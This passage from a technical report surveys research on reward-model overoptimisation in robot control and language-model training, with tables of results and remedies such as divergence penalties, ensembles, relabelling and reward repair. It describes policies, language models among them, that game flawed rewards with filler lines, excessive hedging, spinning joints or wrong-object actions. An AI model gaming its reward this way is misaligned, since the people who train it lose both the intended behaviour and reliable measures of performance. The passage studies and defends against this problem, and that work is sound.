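| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
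| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Whether the penalty applied to actions or to visited states mattered most in the insulin task, where penalising actions prevented disaster but did not improve on the reference policy. Switching from KL to chi-squared made little difference in that task. Penalising states without their actions did even better in the epidemic task, but the chi-squared version of this penalty barely improved on the reference policy in the traffic task.

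The two kinds of penalty are the same for a language model that gives one answer per prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools. With one answer per prompt, a chi-squared penalty raised the gold score from 16.37 to 16.94, and a KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

This is good evidence that small changes in action can defeat an action penalty in a long task. But the four tasks in the table used hand-written proxy rewards, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not vary task length. They also used the true reward to pick the best penalty strengths, which a developer usually can't do.

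### A search rule calibrated on the planner's own plans

Bakshi and Bose designed a rule for planners that needs much less access to the true reward:

1. Before using the planner, someone ranks 100 pairs of its proposed plans, which gives an estimate $\hat\rho$ of the correlation between score and true return, as described in the last section.
2. At every control step, the planner multiplies the standard deviation of its 256 scores by $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ to estimate the error spread $\sigma$.
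3. It gives each plan a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, and no weight below the cut-off. It sets the temperature $\lambda$ so that $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}=\sigma$. If $\hat\rho$ is zero or negative, all plans get equal weight.

The estimated error spread has the same form as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty strength. Bakshi and Bose prove that if $\sigma$ is the true error spread, this temperature gives the largest gain a planner can guarantee whatever the pattern of errors. If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no weighting of the plans can guarantee a gain.

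The resulting search optimises only weakly. If the scores are normally distributed and the reward model orders 75% of the pairs correctly, about a third of the plans get no weight, and the highest-scoring plan gets about five times the average weight. If the model orders 60% correctly, that plan gets less than three times the average, whereas the strongest possible search would give it 256 times the average.

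Bakshi and Bose checked the rule at 2,042 states. When given the true error spread, it lost no true return at any of them. Ordinary hard search gained more on average than the rule in ten of thirteen settings, but it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state, and a planner that searches at every step has many chances to reach such a state. With the spread estimated from 100 correctly ranked pairs, the rule lost at most 0.22 standard deviations at its worst state in twelve of the thirteen settings.

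The next experiments ran whole episodes, with five separate sets of 100 pairs for each task. The simulator ranked these pairs, and the arm tasks used 500 computed labels.

| Task | Reference policy | All plans weighted equally | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 412 | 233 | 357 |
| Hopper | 502 | 418 | 539 |
| Opening a drawer | 898 | 852 | 840 |
| Sliding a plate | 1,111 | 1,051 | 959 |

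The rule succeeded in all 50 runs on each arm task and kept 94% of the reference policy's return on the drawer and 86% on the plate. Hard search with the same reward models earned returns of 611 on the drawer and 351 on the plate, and it failed in some runs. The rule is therefore the safest fix that Bakshi and Bose tested, but the robot would have done better on both arm tasks without searching.

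One possible reason is that the guarantee covers only the choice among 20-step plans, not losses after those steps. The rule also pools the 100 pairs across many states, so it can rely too heavily on the reward model in some of them.

The choice of judge also matters. The planner relied too heavily on the reward model when the person who had labelled the model's training data also ranked the 100 pairs. The average return on the drawer task was then 574, compared with 822 after a correction for ties and 845 with the other researcher's rankings. For small mistakes, the estimated correlation is too high when the covariance between the judge's mistakes and the reward model's errors exceeds about half the variance of the judge's mistakes. Calibration cannot detect a bias that the judge and the reward model share completely.

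### Long tasks, precise tasks and the cost of caution

A limit on divergence must account for task length. An average of 0.01 nats per step allows 2 nats over 200 steps but 10 over 1,000. Limiting the whole episode to 2 nats would limit the cart's average shift to two standard deviations of its usual final position, whatever the task's length, but would allow only small changes to each action. A penalty on visiting unusual states is more selective because it allows changes in action that don't lead to such states.

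Limits on the reward do not transfer easily to long tasks. If a developer applied PAR to each step, a step exactly as good as the reference would earn 0.5, so a policy that could lengthen the episode would earn more reward by doing so. A threshold on the total score would stop this accumulation, but in the mathematics example the model could reach a threshold of 5 with a correct answer or with 34 lines of filler. MONA instead limits how far ahead the policy optimises, which removes the incentive for exploits that take several steps.

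No distance limit can reliably prevent near misses on precise tasks, because the reference policy may often produce them. Suppose it puts half its pegs in the hole and leaves the other half 6 mm away. A policy that always misses and one that always succeeds are then equally far from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 1, so only a better reward can favour the one that succeeds. Precise success may also be rare at first. If one peg in 20 goes in, a policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence of 3.0 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 19. The stricter chi-squared penalty makes rare errors harder to exploit, but it also makes rare skills harder to learn.

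Bounded rewards have a similar drawback. An extra half point of score adds 0.12 to the PAR reward when the policy is level with the reference answer, but only 0.007 when it is already 4 points ahead. If the last few millimetres of accuracy raise the score by half a point, a policy that already scores well gains little reward from learning them.

How much improvement is lost by limiting optimisation depends on how good the reference policy is and how much better a policy could become. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions achieved 84% of the improvement available from the true reward in the traffic task and 86% in the insulin task, but only 11% in the epidemic task. In Bakshi and Bose's window task, even hard search with the learned reward helped, and the calibrated rule gave up part of the gain. But searching at all is hard to justify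 when the reference policy already opens the drawer every time and the reward model ranks the plans barely better than chance.

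## Making the reward model harder to exploit

Weaker optimisation leaves the reward model's flaws in place, but a developer can also try to remove them. The right remedy depends on the flaw. Some reward models contain added error, such as the bonus for fast joints that made the Reacher arm spin. Others are imprecise, and give nearly the full score to a peg that misses its hole by 6 mm. Others reward the wrong goal, as Robometer did when it scored opening the wrong drawer almost as high as opening the right one.

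### Labelling the optimiser's own behaviour

In robot control, the most directly supported remedy is to collect comparisons of the optimiser's current behaviour. Bakshi and Bose tried this on the drawer task using 500 computed labels. They trained a reward model on 250 pairs of recorded clips, let the planner search against it, and took the other 250 pairs from the planner's own episodes. Hard search then achieved a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 pairs came from the original recordings. Adding a cautious ensemble (explained below) raised the return to 975, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. That return exceeded the reference policy's 898 and roughly matched the result of using 2,000 labels on the original recordings.

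For reward models that are linear in a set of features, they also prove how many comparisons are enough to guarantee a gain from search. This number grows in proportion to the variance of the planner's proposals relative to that of the labelled pairs. If the proposals vary twice as widely in some feature, their variance is four times as large, so the guarantee requires about four times as many comparisons. Labelling the planner's own episodes reduces this mismatch.

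The evidence is still limited. It comes from one task, and the increase in successful runs without the ensemble could be due to chance. The labels also came from a program. People might find such clips less informative, since the two researchers could not tell most pairs of the planner's proposals apart.

Language-model developers repeat this process in rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of labellers. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new reward model learned from the labels. PPO then trained the policy against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

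In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances, even when the reward model learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons. Both reward models had the same number of labels, so the improvement must have come from labelling more relevant answers. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked even better, although part of that advantage may come from having four times as much data.

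The gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Each round uses labels on the previous policy's answers, but the next policy can produce answers unlike those. In every round, the reward model's scores diverged from the gold scores at large distances.

New labels also do not undo what a policy has already learned. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest policy instead of restarting from the original one, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the old and new policies worked better, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable, but it discarded the previous round's progress.

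Relabelling can correct added error in behaviour that the policy has started to produce. It can correct a mistaken goal if the labeller notices the mistake, and it can add precision if the labeller can see the difference. But a labeller who misjudges a clip will probably misjudge similar ones in every round. Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not show this failure because the same gold model provided both the labels and the final evaluation.

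### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, with different random starting values and a different order of training examples. They tried three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$: their mean, their minimum, and

$$\bar R-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

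where $\bar R$ is the mean and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement. Bakshi and Bose's cautious ensemble instead subtracts one standard deviation, which has the advantage that rescaling all the scores does not change which option wins. Suppose five models score two answers, and one of them badly overrates answer B:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the five models | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 3.6 |
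| Mean | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Only the plain mean ranks B highest. The other rules lower a high score whenever the models disagree about it, even if the score is correct.

Coste and colleagues tested the first three rules with reward models of 44 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Under best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles achieved final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model with correct labels, and up to about 75% higher with flipped ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were flipped.

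Under PPO, caution reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the remaining overoptimisation without notably lowering performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered performance. Caution also helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy.

Caution does not help against mistakes that all the members learned from the same comparisons. Bakshi and Bose's results under hard search show how much this matters:

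| Task and labels | One reward model | Cautious ensemble | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer, 500 computed labels | 504 | 801 | 898 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 216 | 261 | 898 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 computed labels | 436 | 406 | 1,111 |
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 262 | 295 | 412 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 356 | 374 | 502 |

The penalty worked on the drawer task with computed labels, where only some models in the ensemble overrated the unfamiliar positions that the planner found. With human labels, the drawer opened in only one of ten runs, because all five models had learned from the same undecided pairs. Ensembles can therefore reduce the effect of errors that only some models make, but they cannot supply precision that the labels lack or correct a mistaken goal that all the models share.

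The minimum rule can also underestimate returns on long tasks if it is applied at every step. Suppose five models have independent errors at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the five scores is then on average 0.058 too low. Taking the minimum at each of 200 steps lowers the return by 11.6, whereas taking the minimum of the five total returns lowers it by only 0.8. The step-by-step minimum acts like a negative offset to the reward at each step, which can favour policies that end the episode early. A developer should therefore apply the minimum to whole plans or episodes.

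Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. Weight averaging replaces them with a single network by averaging their corresponding parameters. This is equivalent to averaging their scores when the models are linear, but is at best an approximation for neural networks. The merged model also can't be used to see where the original models disagreed.

Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds, which had learned from different answers. With 70 million parameters, neither weight averaging nor an ensemble mean clearly beat using only the latest reward model. With 160 million parameters, the ensemble mean and minimum did substantially better and came close to the results of pooling all the labels. Weight averaging reduces added error with less compute, but it provides no extra information about close pairs or goals.

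### Restraining the scores

The usual training objective encourages extreme scores. When the preferred answer already scores 5 points higher than the other, the loss for that comparison is 0.007, and raising the lead to 10 points reduces it to 0.00005. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores, without changing the order of the answers.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the problem to the network's final internal state, a vector that the reward model multiplies by a set of weights to obtain the score. When the lengths of these vectors vary too much, some answers get extreme scores. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch do not sum to zero. This penalises a single score of 20 in a batch of otherwise ordinary scores,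 although scores of 20 and −20 would still cancel.

With 8-billion-parameter reward models, this improved accuracy on difficult comparisons by more than 5% over the standard objective. Reinforcement learning against the regularised model produced answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The shorter answers suggest that the policy was exploiting length less. Hong and colleagues use "over-optimization" for a reward model that improves on familiar data while getting worse on new prompts or answers, which is overfitting in this report's terms. The results after reinforcement learning are therefore the more relevant evidence.

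The penalty also sets the constant offset that comparisons leave undetermined, by putting the average score near zero. This zero point may be wrong for long tasks, because a pointless step that scores above average still gets a positive score. The method reduces added error but provides no new information about what people want.

### Treating close scores as equal

A reward model can rank good answers above bad ones and still make arbitrary distinctions among the good ones. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity. They used a popular reward model to score answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic scored −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, scored −19.3, although both answers are correct. Jack Sock, who did not win, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. Training a policy on such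 scores can turn these differences into a systematic preference for whatever causes them.

A reward model's discriminative ability is the chance that it scores a better answer higher than a worse one by more than a set tolerance. Its specificity is the chance that it scores two equally good answers within that tolerance of each other. A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and zero specificity if its errors are small enough that better answers always win by more than the tolerance, but large enough that equally good answers always differ by more than the tolerance.

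Their remedy works on an existing reward model. It scores each answer several times, randomly switching off a small part of the network each time, and uses the variation to estimate the score's uncertainty. It then estimates the probability that two answers' scores lie within $\Delta$ of each other, groups answers for which this probability is high, and gives the groups whole-number rewards in order of their average score. The table shows the effect on four reward models, using RewardBench 2 prompts that have several correct answers.

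| Reward model | Discriminative ability before and after (%) | Specificity before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 |

Surprisingly, this method is less likely to group two answers with the same average score when their scores are uncertain, because two uncertain values are less likely to lie close together. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the fixed distance $\Delta$. Taking more samples to estimate the uncertainty did not improve the results, which fits this explanation.

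Viswanathan and colleagues also trained reward models on a deliberate mixture of comparisons, with 80% rewarding instruction-following and 20% rewarding hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores learned to hedge excessively and got worse at following instructions. Grouping the scores limited the hedging and preserved instruction-following, but clipping extreme scores failed badly.

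They used the four published reward models to compare raw and grouped scores in 24 settings, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three runs per setting. Grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in ten settings and never worsened them by that much. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold, but ten gains and no losses would be unlikely if grouping had no effect. A few runs with grouped scores still degenerated, and grouping made training 15% slower.

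Grouping removes added error but may lose precision. In the peg example, a tolerance of 0.1 would treat every position within 9 mm of the hole's centre as equal to a perfect placement, although the peg only goes in if it is within 3 mm. Bakshi and Bose's planner failed because it lacked the same small distinctions that grouping discards. The method is safest where many answers are equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues tested it only on language models.

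### Removing the wrong object's influence

None of these changes to the scores would stop Robometer from rewarding the robot for opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues corrected this error by changing the images Robometer received. After each simulated attempt, their software copies the final state of the scene, moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting position, and renders new images for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, and the attempt receives a low score.

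On the drawer task, training with this reward raised successes by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, close to the results of training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the success rate was similar to that of ordinary Robometer training, but wrong-object failures fell from 24.2% to 10.8%, with a wide interval for the difference of about 3 to 23 points.

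Control experiments support this explanation. Rendering the scene again without moving the objects back did not help, so the repair does not come from the second set of images alone. Giving zero reward whenever another object moved failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers. Subtracting the score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer also failed, because Robometer gave the two instructions nearly the same score.

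The remedy requires no human labels, but training must run in a simulator that can reset individual objects. The finished policy can run on a real robot without the simulator. The remedy corrects one kind of mistaken goal, where the robot earns reward by acting on the wrong object. It would not change the score Robometer gives a robot that grips the right object badly.

### Correcting a reward written by hand

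Developers of control systems can often write down a rough reward, even if a policy would exploit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep such a reward and learn a correction $g$ from preferences:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

where taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and compare its episodes with those of a reference policy. Suppose the traffic policy that blocks the on-ramp earns a written return of 10 and ordinary driving earns 6, but the labeller prefers ordinary driving. The correction has to close a gap of 4 points. It could raise the reward for driving or lower the reward for blocking, and the comparison alone does not settle which. Their training objective favours lowering it, and discourages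 changes wherever the written reward already agrees with the labeller.

They tested the method in simulations of traffic, insulin dosing, an epidemic and watering tomatoes. After two rounds of correction, it beat every alternative except in traffic, where it matched one that learned the whole reward from preferences. By the end, it matched or beat all of them. It remained competitive when the reference policy was random, because that policy only has to provide a useful contrast. In theory, with unlimited error-free preferences based on regret, the best policy under the repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy.

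When optimisation continued after the last correction, performance held up or improved in the traffic and epidemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. This fits the concern about long tasks, since insulin episodes last 5,760 steps and the others at most 300, but the tasks also differ in many other ways. All the preferences came from the simulators' true rewards, each condition had only three runs, and none of the tasks involved robot manipulation.

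Reward repair corrects mistaken goals in a written reward if the comparisons expose them. It can also preserve the written reward's precision. A reward computed from the distance to a target peaks exactly at the target, while one learned from a few hundred comparisons may peak several millimetres away.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, apply a similar idea to robots, mainly to reduce the number of preference labels needed. Their starting reward can be a simple distance formula, a program written by GPT-5, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. A network takes the starting reward as one of its inputs and learns an adjustment to it from preferences. On a simulated button-pressing task, retraining a demonstration-based reward on preferences led to 20% success, while keeping it fixed and learning an adjustment led to 100%. Across their simulated tasks,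 the method generally learned faster than a standard one that started without a reward.

The adjustment always lies between −1 and 1, and Cao and colleagues rescale the starting reward to a standard deviation of 1. The adjustment can therefore change the difference between two steps' rewards by at most 2. If the starting reward scores a bad step more than two standard deviations above a good one, no number of comparisons can reverse that ranking. Cao and colleagues compared learning speed but did not compare weak with strong optimisation, so their results do not show how well the combined reward resists exploitation.

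When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this approach on their own tasks, even a large number of comparisons did not reliably fix the reward. The method drew its comparisons from the behaviour of a policy trained on the flawed reward, and that policy rarely produced a good alternative for the labeller to prefer.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A robot may make thousands of attempts before a peg goes in by chance, so precise tasks often need a progress reward to guide it before the first success. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the estimated progress in state $s$, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. If the reward at each step is the gain in $\Phi$, a robot whose peg is 6 mm from the hole, at an estimated progress of 0.96, can earn only 0.04 more by finishing. Even a small risk of knocking the peg away could outweigh that gain.

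Policy-preserving shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to a separate main reward, such as 1 for a successful insertion. Over an episode, the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the developer sets $\Phi$ to zero when the episode ends, the total discounted shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy that starts in the same state. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, moving from a progress of 0.61 to 0.96 still gives the robot an immediate reward of 0.34, so it learns which movements help. Holding the peg at 0.96 reduces the reward by about 0.01 per step. Tan and colleagues used this kind of shaping to stop their robots from lingering just short of the goal.

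Because the additions have the same total for every policy, errors in $\Phi$ cannot change which policy is best. They can still slow learning or lead a training algorithm with limited time to a worse policy. For the same reason, shaping cannot correct errors in the main reward. If the success check accepts either drawer, opening the upper one remains worth as much as opening the middle one at the same step, however accurately $\Phi$ tracks the middle drawer. If the check accepts a peg 6 mm from the centre, shaping will help the robot reach a position that the check wrongly counts as success.
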